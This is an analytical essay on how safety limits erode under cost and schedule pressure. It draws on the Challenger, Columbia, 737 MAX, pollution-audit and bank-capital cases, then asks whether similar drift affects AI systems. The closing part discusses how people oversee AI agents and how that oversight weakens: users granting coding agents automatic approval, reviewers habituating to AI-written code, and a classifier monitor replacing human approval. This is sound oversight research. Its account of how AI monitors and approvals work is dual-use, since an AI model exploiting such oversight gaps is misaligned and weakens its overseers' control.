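Further tests persuaded Marshall's managers that the backup ring was unreliable, and in December 1982 they reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required such systems to survive the failure of a part, so the joint needed a waiver. An official signed it in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied any connection. Many managers still believed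 that the backup would nearly always work.

Hot gas damaged two more rings in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that erosion could never exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed in a laboratory test. Because of this 5 per cent margin, managers decided that the damage was no reason to delay future launches. The original standard had allowed no damage, but NASA now permitted an amount that it had worked out after the damage appeared.

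A safety check then made the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians tested the joints for leaks with compressed air, and NASA raised the air pressure because the protective putty could hide a ring that was not sealing. The higher pressure also blew holes in the putty that directed jets of hot gas at the rings. In the joints at the boosters' nozzles, the share of flights with damage or escaping gas rose from 12 to 56 per cent after the first increase in pressure, and to 88 per cent after a further increase. Engineers at both organisations knew about this and accepted it.

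In January 1985, the shuttle flew with its booster joints at 53°F (12°C), its coldest launch yet. Hot gas got past main rings and, for the first time, heated a backup ring. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this more likely, but judged the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". An 18-page analysis had been cut to one chart by the time it reached the top-level review, and the chart did not mention temperature.

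A flight that April contradicted the calculation. When engineers took apart one of the nozzle joints, they found the main ring had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The calculation assumed the ring would seal, but this one never did. The backup ring also eroded, but it held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until somebody fixes the problem or justifies going ahead. He waived it for each of the next six flights. Senior managers outside Marshall apparently did not know the constraint existed.

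By December, Marshall's director of engineering wanted long-standing problems closed. A Thiokol engineer drafted a request to close the O-ring problem while his colleagues were still working on a repair. Asked why, he told the commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem as closed in the tracking system five days before Challenger's last launch, and Mulloy later called the closure an error.

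On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, and their managers overruled them. The people discussing the risk compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern. Across all flights, there was damage on all four at 63°F or below and on three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F (−1°C). According to the Presidential Commission, the officials who made the final decision did not know of the engineers' advice.

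### What schedule and budget did

Cost influenced the shuttle's booster joint from the start. When NASA chose Thiokol in 1973, its evaluators ranked the company last of four bidders on design and development, but Thiokol's bid was the cheapest. The selection officials decided they could easily correct the technical weaknesses. Vaughan adds that NASA later cut its safety staff even as it flew the shuttle more often.

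Vaughan read the original records and found that NASA's staff had consistently followed their own decision process. She had expected to find that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

In her account, financial pressure changed what people considered a good enough reason to stop flying. NASA needed to keep to its schedule to secure its yearly funding from Congress. It grounded the shuttle for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not stop flying long enough to investigate an ambiguous problem thoroughly. The O-ring problem seemed ambiguous because a flight with damage often preceded one with little or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Later the damage became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

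Vaughan calls it "structural secrecy" when an organisation's structure hides how serious a problem is from the people overseeing it. Reviewers depended on the project team for their data and could do little to test it, so four levels of review mostly confirmed what the team already believed. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next attempt look safer.

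A grid company could gradually lose its safety margin in the same way, without anyone deciding to trade safety for £4 million a year. This would happen if its managers demanded strong evidence before lowering a limit but accepted weak evidence for keeping or raising one.

### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003. Insulating foam fell off the fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return 16 days later. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, reports that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission and that NASA had repeatedly called this an acceptable risk without a proper analysis. The head of the shuttle programme later said of the foam, "We were comfortable with it." While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for satellite images of the damage, but managers refused because they regarded the damage as something to repair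 after landing.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam that struck the shuttle's wing. The organisational causes it listed included tight budgets, schedule pressure and "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices". NASA had set up a new safety office after Challenger, but it never gave the office the direct authority that the Challenger commission had demanded. Safety staff at NASA's centres still got their funding from the programmes they were checking. Budgets then fell, and NASA cut safety staff again.

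Some of this may have been ordinary forgetting. UT News' *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes research by Polidoro, who found that after a serious error, firms focus on safety and give less attention to efficiency and innovation. As the memory fades, they return to those other goals and new errors follow. Vaughan thinks it is impossible to know how much forgetting contributed at NASA, because decisions by the White House and Congress were also undoing the reforms.

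The similarities between the Challenger and Columbia accidents support Vaughan's theory, but Columbia is a weak test of it. Both accidents happened at NASA, and Vaughan worked on the Columbia investigation board's staff and wrote a chapter of its report, so the board's conclusions are not independent of hers. In her favour, she had predicted another accident in her 1996 book because the underlying causes remained.

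### Ships that sailed closer to the limit

Ferries are a closer match for infrastructure because companies run them every day for profit. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving with its bow doors open. Rasmussen mapped the decisions behind the accident. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had made the ship less stable. Separately, the operator had moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure, and had put the crew under time pressure. Rasmussen argues that people in different departments were each trying to save money, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. He doesn't say how much each decision saved, so the case shows how savings in different places can interact but not how strong the financial pressure was.

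In 2012, the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* hit rocks off the Italian island of Giglio, and 32 people died. The captain had left the standard course to pass close to the shore in a "ship's salute". Salutes were common, and the island's mayor had thanked one captain for the spectacle. A criminal suit quoted in *Rasmussen and practical drift* alleged that the company's directors promoted them as an effective marketing tool. If so, each safe salute helped promote the next, and the deviation earned the company money, much as heavier loading would for a grid company.

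### Doubts about drift

Researchers chose nearly all of these cases because they ended in disaster. Organisations that never have an accident may tolerate just as many departures from their standards. Vaughan's account suggests this, because many parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission, but only two of these problems destroyed a shuttle. Accepting an anomaly is therefore a poor predictor of disaster by itself. Researchers can avoid some of this bias by studying organisations before anything goes wrong, as *On the Edge* does for nuclear power, or by including companies that had no accidents, as the studies of airline profits and workplace injuries do. Those studies support a modest link between financial pressure and harm.

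A related objection is that ordinary adaptation looks like deviance once people know that an accident followed. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, quoted in *Rasmussen and practical drift*, argues that departures from procedure may be as common before safe outcomes as before accidents. An investigator looking for broken rules after an accident will always find some. Vaughan largely agrees that NASA's decisions made sense to the people who made them. But hindsight does not explain everything about Challenger. Months before the accident, the erosion of 0.171 inches exceeded the calculated maximum. In July 1985, Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly warned in writing that a similar failure in a joint between segments could kill the crew.

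Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, goes further and argues that variation in how people work is normally a "drift to success", through which they learn to handle uncertainty. Rasmussen partly agrees, noting that workers almost never follow instructions to the letter and that civil servants can go on strike simply by obeying every rule. A human dispatcher on a power grid who departs from procedure during an unforeseen storm may prevent a blackout.

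Hollnagel's argument is strongest when people learn something from departing from a safety requirement. NASA flew the space shuttle for years despite damage to its O-rings, and the successful flights added confidence but no understanding of the joint. The Rogers Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed.

### Airliners and the value of leaving things alone

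Commercial aviation shows that cost pressure does not always erode safety. Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, summarise John Downer's explanation that airliners are reliable because manufacturers change their designs very slowly while airlines fly them for an enormous number of hours. Downer called the industry's strategy "innovative restraint". Flying reveals flaws, and the lessons still apply to the next aircraft because it is much like the last.

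This kind of safety costs manufacturers money because they give up improvements they could have sold. One of the ten experts Hayes and Skogstad interviewed described a company that spent five years on a component, certified it, and then refused to change it unless something went badly wrong. Hayes and Skogstad argue that the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when people underestimate how much a design has changed.

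People in the industry more commonly credit the safety of airliners to strict certification and redundant parts than to restraint in changing designs. The two explanations are hard to separate because demanding certification also makes change slow and expensive. With an AI controller, strict certification might not slow change. If an AI can certify a new version of the grid dispatcher overnight, the company can keep the safety proofs and still change the software often. Some of the regulators Hayes and Skogstad interviewed already worry that AI developers will release new versions before anyone has learned how the old ones perform in service.

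### From rocket joints to certified controllers

A formal guarantee would have prevented some of what happened at NASA. Rasmussen thought the most promising way to counter drift toward unsafe operation was to identify the boundary of safe operation and show it to the people working near it. He suggested that working close to a known boundary may be safer than keeping a large margin that wears away unpredictably. A written specification provides such a boundary. Engineers set the tolerance first and the controller has to meet it, whereas NASA worked out how much damage to permit after seeing the damage.

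Managers at NASA grew more comfortable with each safe landing, but the decision module, the software that enforces the boundary, applies the same test to every command, no matter how many have gone well before. NASA's engineers could inspect the rings only after a flight, and they then argued about what the damage meant. The grid's runtime monitor could check the model against measurements every few minutes and hand control to the backup if the two differed. People still decide how large a difference should trigger the handover, and frequent false alarms would cost money and give them a reason to raise the threshold.

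Independent checking would be easier too. NASA's safety staff could not run their own tests, but a regulator can run a proof checker on its own computers. The regulator would still lack independent knowledge of the grid. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson to AI. Leveson argues that accidents often occur when a controller's model of a process does not match the process. If the company supplies all the measurements behind the world model, the regulator depends on the company much as NASA's reviewers depended on the booster team. A certificate showing only "1 in 10,000" could hide as much as the single chart that replaced 18 pages of analysis.

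A guarantee protects least against exceptions that become routine. The launch constraint on the space shuttle's boosters was a written rule with a formal waiver procedure, and NASA's Lawrence Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. An AI dispatcher that acts every five minutes issues about 105,000 commands a year. If one command in a thousand needed a waiver, control room operators would sign about two a week. After a year without an incident, few people would still regard the waivers as exceptional, and the company could reasonably propose writing them into the specification.

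The specification itself can drift in this way. NASA's reviewers concentrated on damage outside their previous experience, so every new worst case widened the range they considered normal. Suppose the grid company raises its 500 MW line limit by 2 per cent a year for five years, and each year the regulator compares the proposal with the limit then in force. No step exceeds 11 MW, but the limit ends up at 552 MW. The total increase of 52 MW is more than twice the 25 MW increase that the company might once have had to justify in full. The version history records every step, but it helps only if somebody compares the latest specification with the first one.

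## Do regulators and paid verifiers hold the line?

In the example of a line limit that gradually rises from 500 to 552 MW, the regulator approves every step. Regulators and outside verifiers are supposed to resist pressure to relax such limits, but their checks can also weaken, even when the written rules stay the same. This gradual weakening is often called regulatory drift.

A regulator without enough engineers may let a grid company's own employees do part of the checking, an arrangement called delegation. It may also exempt one product from a new rule, or delay the rule until the industry is ready. If it leaves the checking to private verifiers, they may win clients by being lenient. The most serious charge against a regulator is capture, meaning that it has come to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Capture is hard to recognise from outside, because a regulator that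 relaxes a rule may have concluded that the rule was too strict.

### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, though under strict formal rules. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a full audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the readings they reported.

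The state's pollution regulator let the researchers test a new audit system. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to use private audit firms. They randomly assigned 233 of them to the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Payment | By the plant, about 24,000 rupees | From a central fund, 45,000 rupees |
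| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

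Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and 73 per cent of their readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of that limit. The colleges found that 59 per cent of the plants exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut these false readings by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

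About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system than in the comparison group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall at 28 per cent. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so an honest report posed little risk to a plant slightly over them.

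Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. The condition used earlier for a grid company's promise, *g* < *q* × *V*, helps to explain why the changes might depend on each other. For an auditor, *g* is the future business that a lenient report secures, *q* is the chance of detection and *V* is what the auditor loses if caught. Random assignment removes most of *g*, repeat readings raise *q*, and a better fee raises *V*. If the plant still chose its auditor, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to the auditor no matter how well the work paid. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus also mattered by itself, since reported pollution under the new system jumped just when the bonus began.

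Gujarat extended the reforms to the whole state in 2015, using software that assigns auditors at random. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national audit rules that also require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. Companies can still hire auditors to check their own compliance, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

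### Test stations that compete for customers

If plants shop for lenient auditors, having more auditors to choose from could make audits more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) looked for this effect in 28 million vehicle emissions tests that 11,423 licensed stations in New York State carried out between 2007 and 2010. Most of these stations also repaired cars. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations had to compete in other ways. An owner whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to come back the following year.

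Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so this increase means that roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The pass rate kept rising up to about the sixth rival. New stations, which still had to win customers, responded about four times as strongly to nearby rivals as established ones did.

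Rival stations were not located at random, and cars in busy districts may differ from cars elsewhere. Bennett and colleagues therefore controlled for each car's mileage, age, make and model and for the neighbourhood, and looked for more direct signs of cheating. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. At ordinary stations, competition raised the pass rate of cars from before the 2001 model year but had almost no effect on newer ones. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer memory, and the test rules made this easier for the older cars. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits both patterns. State inspectors were active throughout, auditing stations nearly 7,000 times and revoking 66 licences in 2010 alone.

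A proof checker is less open to this kind of leniency, but people still have to judge the world model and the specification. If the grid company could choose among several certification bodies, the most lenient one would have an advantage. Bond ratings, which also depend on judgement, provide a precedent. Bennett and colleagues cite a study by Becker and Milbourn, who found that ratings rose when a third large agency entered the market.

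### An aircraft maker that checked its own design

Under delegation, a company's own employees check its work. The FAA has long authorised employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve parts of a design on its behalf, while the manufacturer continues to pay them. In 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that it would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all of this work itself.

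Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, when two different kinds of sensor both indicated a problem, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds. MCAS could then move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time, repeatedly, and one faulty sensor could trigger it.

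Boeing did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment describing the stronger version. Some FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they did not. Boeing's analysis also assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within about four seconds. According to the House transportation committee's final report (2020), a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

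Boeing had a financial incentive to keep the change quiet. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX, and drawing attention to a powerful new function made that requirement more likely. The House committee also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA perceived undue pressure. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

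Weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more. In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules. Manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and managers may not interfere with those employees. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will react.

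The same law barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after two years unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two more versions of the MAX missed that deadline, and in December 2022 Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements.

The FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue the certificates that clear each finished aircraft to fly, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing them in alternate weeks with the FAA, which would free FAA inspectors to spend more time watching production. A month later, the agency raised its limit on Boeing's 737 production from 38 to 42 a month. It had imposed the limit after a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024.

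Letting Boeing issue certificates again is a limited step, because the certificates confirm that an aircraft matches its approved design, and the problem with MCAS was in the design. Alternating weeks also lets the FAA check Boeing's inspectors. If the FAA finds many more defects in its weeks than Boeing finds in the others, it will have reason to take the job back.

### Banks that measure their own risk

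Bank regulators let banks measure their own risk. They require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Suppose a bank needs capital equal to 8 per cent of its loans after weighting them for risk. A £100 million loan portfolio with a weight of 100 per cent requires £8 million of capital. If the bank's own model gives a weight of 50 per cent, it needs only £4 million. Capital is expensive, so the bank gains from a model that produces a lower estimate of risk. JPMorgan's traders gained when a new model halved their measured risk.

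Germany introduced this model-based approach in stages, so Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2014) could compare loans made under the banks' own models with loans made under the simpler standard rules. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, they report that the models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. For a group of loans with a predicted default rate of 1 per cent, an error of that size would mean an actual rate of 1.5 to 2 per cent. Loans made under the models had higher default and loss rates than loans made under the standard rules, but lower risk weights. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that they recognised the extra risk even though their regulatory models did not capture it.

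In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Behn, Haselmann and Vig add that the reform raised the overall credit risk of financial institutions, contrary to its stated aim. They argue that simpler, more transparent rules would work better.

Regulators chose a compromise called the output floor. It lets banks keep their models but limits how far the results can fall below those of the standard method. Under the British version, described in PillarIQ's *Basel 3.1*, the floor is 72.5 per cent. If the standard method gives the £100 million portfolio a weight of 100 per cent, the bank needs at least £5.8 million of capital, whatever its model estimates. (In practice the floor applies to the bank's total, so a cautious result for one portfolio can offset an optimistic one for another.)

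The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from many countries set common standards, agreed on the floor in 2017 and planned to phase it in from 2022. Britain first planned to start in 2025, but the Bank of England moved the date to January 2026 and then to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans, competitiveness and growth. It published its final rules in January 2026, according to KPMG's *Basel 3.1*. The delay to the floor may prove modest, because the full 72.5 per cent is still due in January 2030, as in the EU (JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*).

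Rules for the models that banks use in trading have been delayed further, to 2028 in Britain. The financial news service IFR reports that the British regulator wanted more time to coordinate with other countries, and that American officials had weakened their own plans after fierce lobbying. In March 2026 the United States proposed not applying the floor to banks' trading businesses at all. Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) describes the resulting calls for Europe to do something similar. Banks can move trading between financial centres, so a country that keeps the stricter rule may lose business, as an emissions testing station may if it fails too many cars.

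### How to tell capture from honest judgement

The auditors' readings in Gujarat clustered just below the limit, but the colleges' readings did not. Duflo and colleagues could therefore rule out two explanations other than false reporting: that plants were cleaning up just enough to comply, and that a captured state had set the limit at a level most plants could meet. The auditors' reports alone would have looked much the same in an honest system as in a corrupt one.

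The other studies also relied on comparisons that the checkers did not control. In New York, the stations with nothing to gain from leniency did not become more lenient. In Germany, the interest rates showed how risky the banks considered a loan when their own money was at stake. A grid regulator could make similar comparisons by measuring line temperatures itself, or by asking whether the company assumes the same blackout risk when it buys insurance as in its world model.

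These methods are good at exposing false measurements but less helpful when a regulator openly chooses a looser rule, because a decision can benefit an industry and still be right. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It had warned pilots about the fault and expected the repair to arrive long before most of those crashes would happen, so the decision may have been an honest misjudgement rather than capture, made with information that came largely from Boeing. A regulator that depends on a company for its facts can reach the company's conclusions without a corrupt motive.

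A pattern over time would be stronger evidence of capture than contacts between officials and industry, since regulators have to talk to the companies they oversee. It would look suspicious if a regulator accepted weak evidence for loosening limits but demanded much better evidence for tightening them, or if it accepted a company's argument that the regulator's own engineers had already rejected.

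### Loosening rules for AI's sake

AI has recently become a reason to relax the rules for other infrastructure. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of American nuclear regulation, and the order listed AI among the industries that more reactors could power. It gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and required it to finish revising its regulations by November 2026. The NRC also had to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, carries some risk, and the ALARA principle, which requires plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already below the legal limit. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the agency's commissioners.

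The Department of Energy moved faster, using its own authority over a group of experimental reactors. It wanted at least three of them running by 4 July 2026. In January 2026, NPR reported that the department had rewritten its internal safety rules and shared them with the reactor companies but not with the public. The new rules were hundreds of pages shorter, dropped ALARA, and raised the radiation dose at which a worker's exposure triggers an official investigation.

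The reformers have a serious case. According to the order, the NRC guards against remote risks without counting the harm of having too little nuclear power. That harm is real, since air pollution from coal kills people every year and slow licensing can keep coal plants running longer. Scientists disagree about whether very small doses of radiation do any harm, and ALARA sets no clear point at which a plant has done enough. The department says its changes remove unnecessary burdens without compromising safety. Some new reactors are also much smaller than those the NRC wrote its rules for, so a requirement that made sense for a large plant may be pointless for them.

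These arguments could justify particular changes, just as temperature measurements justified higher ratings for power lines. They support a fixed deadline less well, because nobody knew in May 2025 how long checking the new rules would take. And because the department rewrote the rules in private, outsiders cannot tell whether it had better evidence or simply wanted the reactors sooner.

The EU has postponed rules that would apply directly to an AI grid dispatcher. Its AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running road traffic or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. Suppliers of such systems must manage the risks, keep automatic logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Its main argument was that the technical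 standards explaining how to comply were not ready.

It is reasonable to delay enforcing a rule that companies cannot yet follow, but a later start leaves more systems outside the rules. The Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Suppliers of AI for critical infrastructure may also assess their own compliance, without an outside certifier.

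Delegation, too, has a reasonable defence, because the engineers who design an aircraft or a grid controller usually understand it better than a government inspector does. A regulator that insisted on checking everything might do it slowly and badly. Banks' models also had a sensible purpose, since a rule that demands the same capital for a safe loan as for a risky one encourages banks to make the risky loan, which pays more. The evidence from Germany is a reason to limit how much a company can gain from its own estimates, and the output floor does this without abandoning the models.

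### The AI companies' new auditors

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

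The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December. According to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

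The accord covers AI developers and AI chipmakers and does not mention formal guarantees. It still matters for infrastructure because a future grid dispatcher may well contain a model from one of these companies, and a grid regulator would probably want to rely on the audit.

The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor. The announced commitments do not require anyone else to approve the choice, set the fee or repeat a sample of the auditor's tests. In these respects the plan resembles the old system in Gujarat. Each company will also write its own minimum standards, which are due a month after the deadline for hiring its auditor, so the auditor may start work without a settled standard to apply.

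These companies are under far more public scrutiny than a textile plant in Gujarat, and a well-known auditor would risk its reputation by missing something serious. But only six companies have signed, so an auditor that lost one of them would lose a large part of the market.

Such arrangements tend to be partial, as American finance shows. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies, with the power to investigate and fine them. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former heads of the securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly. Congress did not require this, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

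The accord has no equivalent of that oversight body yet. Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). With a budget and the power to use it, the board could assign the auditors itself and pay a second team to repeat some of their tests unannounced, the role the engineering colleges had in Gujarat.

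## Has this begun with AI systems?

No certified AI dispatcher is in service, so the closest evidence comes from AI systems under weaker limits, such as constraints written by engineers, a regulator's permit, or a person who approves each action. The table lists these systems, starting with the one whose limits most resemble a formal guarantee. None of them appears to have a machine-checked proof.

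| System | Limits | Check before each action | Who can loosen the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling controller | Written constraints on the cooling system | Two automatic checks against the constraints | Google |
| Driverless taxis | Permits, vehicle standards and the company's own software | The car's software | The company, with a regulator's permission for some changes |
| Coding agent with automatic review | Kinds of action the developer wants blocked | A second AI, which can make mistakes | The developer and the user |
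| Coding agent with human approval | The user's judgement | The user | The user |
| AI that advises plant staff | The staff's judgement | The staff | The plant's owner |

A limit that depends on someone's attention is easier to relax than a written specification, so a certified system may weaken more slowly than the lower rows suggest.

### Google's cooling controller

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built an AI that recommended ways to cool Google's data centres with less energy. Staff vetted the recommendations and carried them out by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the staff found this too much work and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. By August 2018, the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

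The design resembles the Simplex architecture. Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The AI discards actions it has little confidence in, then picks the remaining action predicted to use the least energy within constraints set by the staff. The data centre's local control system checks the commands against its own constraints. If the AI breaks a constraint, the system switches smoothly to a neutral state. Conventional control rules serve as the backup, and staff can override the AI at any time. The main difference from a certified system is the world model, because Gamble and Gao give no proven bound on the error in the networks' predictions.

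Google also restricted the AI to a narrow range of operation, which Gamble and Gao acknowledge gave up some savings. The savings still grew from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent in nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute the growth to the AI learning from more data, so it isn't evidence that anybody had widened the limits. But they also announced that Google would widen the range "as the technology matures, for even greater reductions".

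Google had thus made one relaxation and planned another. The first, removing human approval, came with eight new safeguards, and an automatic check every five minutes may well be more reliable than a tired employee. The second, widening the range, is harder to judge because Gamble and Gao gave no figures for the old or new range and no test of when the technology would count as mature. Google's reasons were good results so far and the prospect of more savings, which a drifting organisation could also give. But Google was well placed to recalibrate properly, because it could compare predicted and measured temperatures every five minutes and widen the range in small steps.

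Google could make this decision without anyone else's consent, so the limits were not binding in the sense used here. It had less reason to abuse that freedom than a grid company would, because much of the damage from an overheated data centre falls on Google's own servers and services.

### How supervision changes with experience

The best measurements of people relaxing their control over AI come from software, where AIs called coding agents write programs and run commands on users' computers. In early 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked users by default to approve each action, but they could let it approve its own actions instead.

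Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, and those with 750 sessions more than 40 per cent. The longest 0.1 per cent of uninterrupted stretches of work by agents lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier, although the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

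Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its stretches of work, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had changed how they supervise, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. If so, the rise in automatic approval is not simply a loss of control.

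The reasons for the interruptions make this less reassuring. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections, which accounted for 32 per cent of cases. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped it because they had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but most of these interruptions seem to be about getting the work done. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, in which case experience explains only part of the difference between users.

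People can supervise an AI agent by interrupting it only if they have time to do so. In a broader sample of actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. A grid operator might have a few minutes to reverse a command that is slowly overheating a line, but no time once protective equipment has disconnected the line.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over time who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written changes to open-source software. They approved 30.1 per cent of the changes in the first half of their observed period and 36.8 per cent in the second. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient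 in general.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that approval rates may have risen because the AI's code improved. They favour habituation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would have the same effect, since reviewers have less to say about it. The evidence that reviewers became more lenient with several agents, by similar amounts, is more persuasive, though few reviewers had worked with more than one. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to insert known faults into the code and count how many the reviewers catch.

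### Replacing human approval with a second AI

Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind before changing its product. In August 2026, it announced that a second AI, a classifier, would take over the approvals by default for most subscribers. The classifier checks each action and blocks any that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

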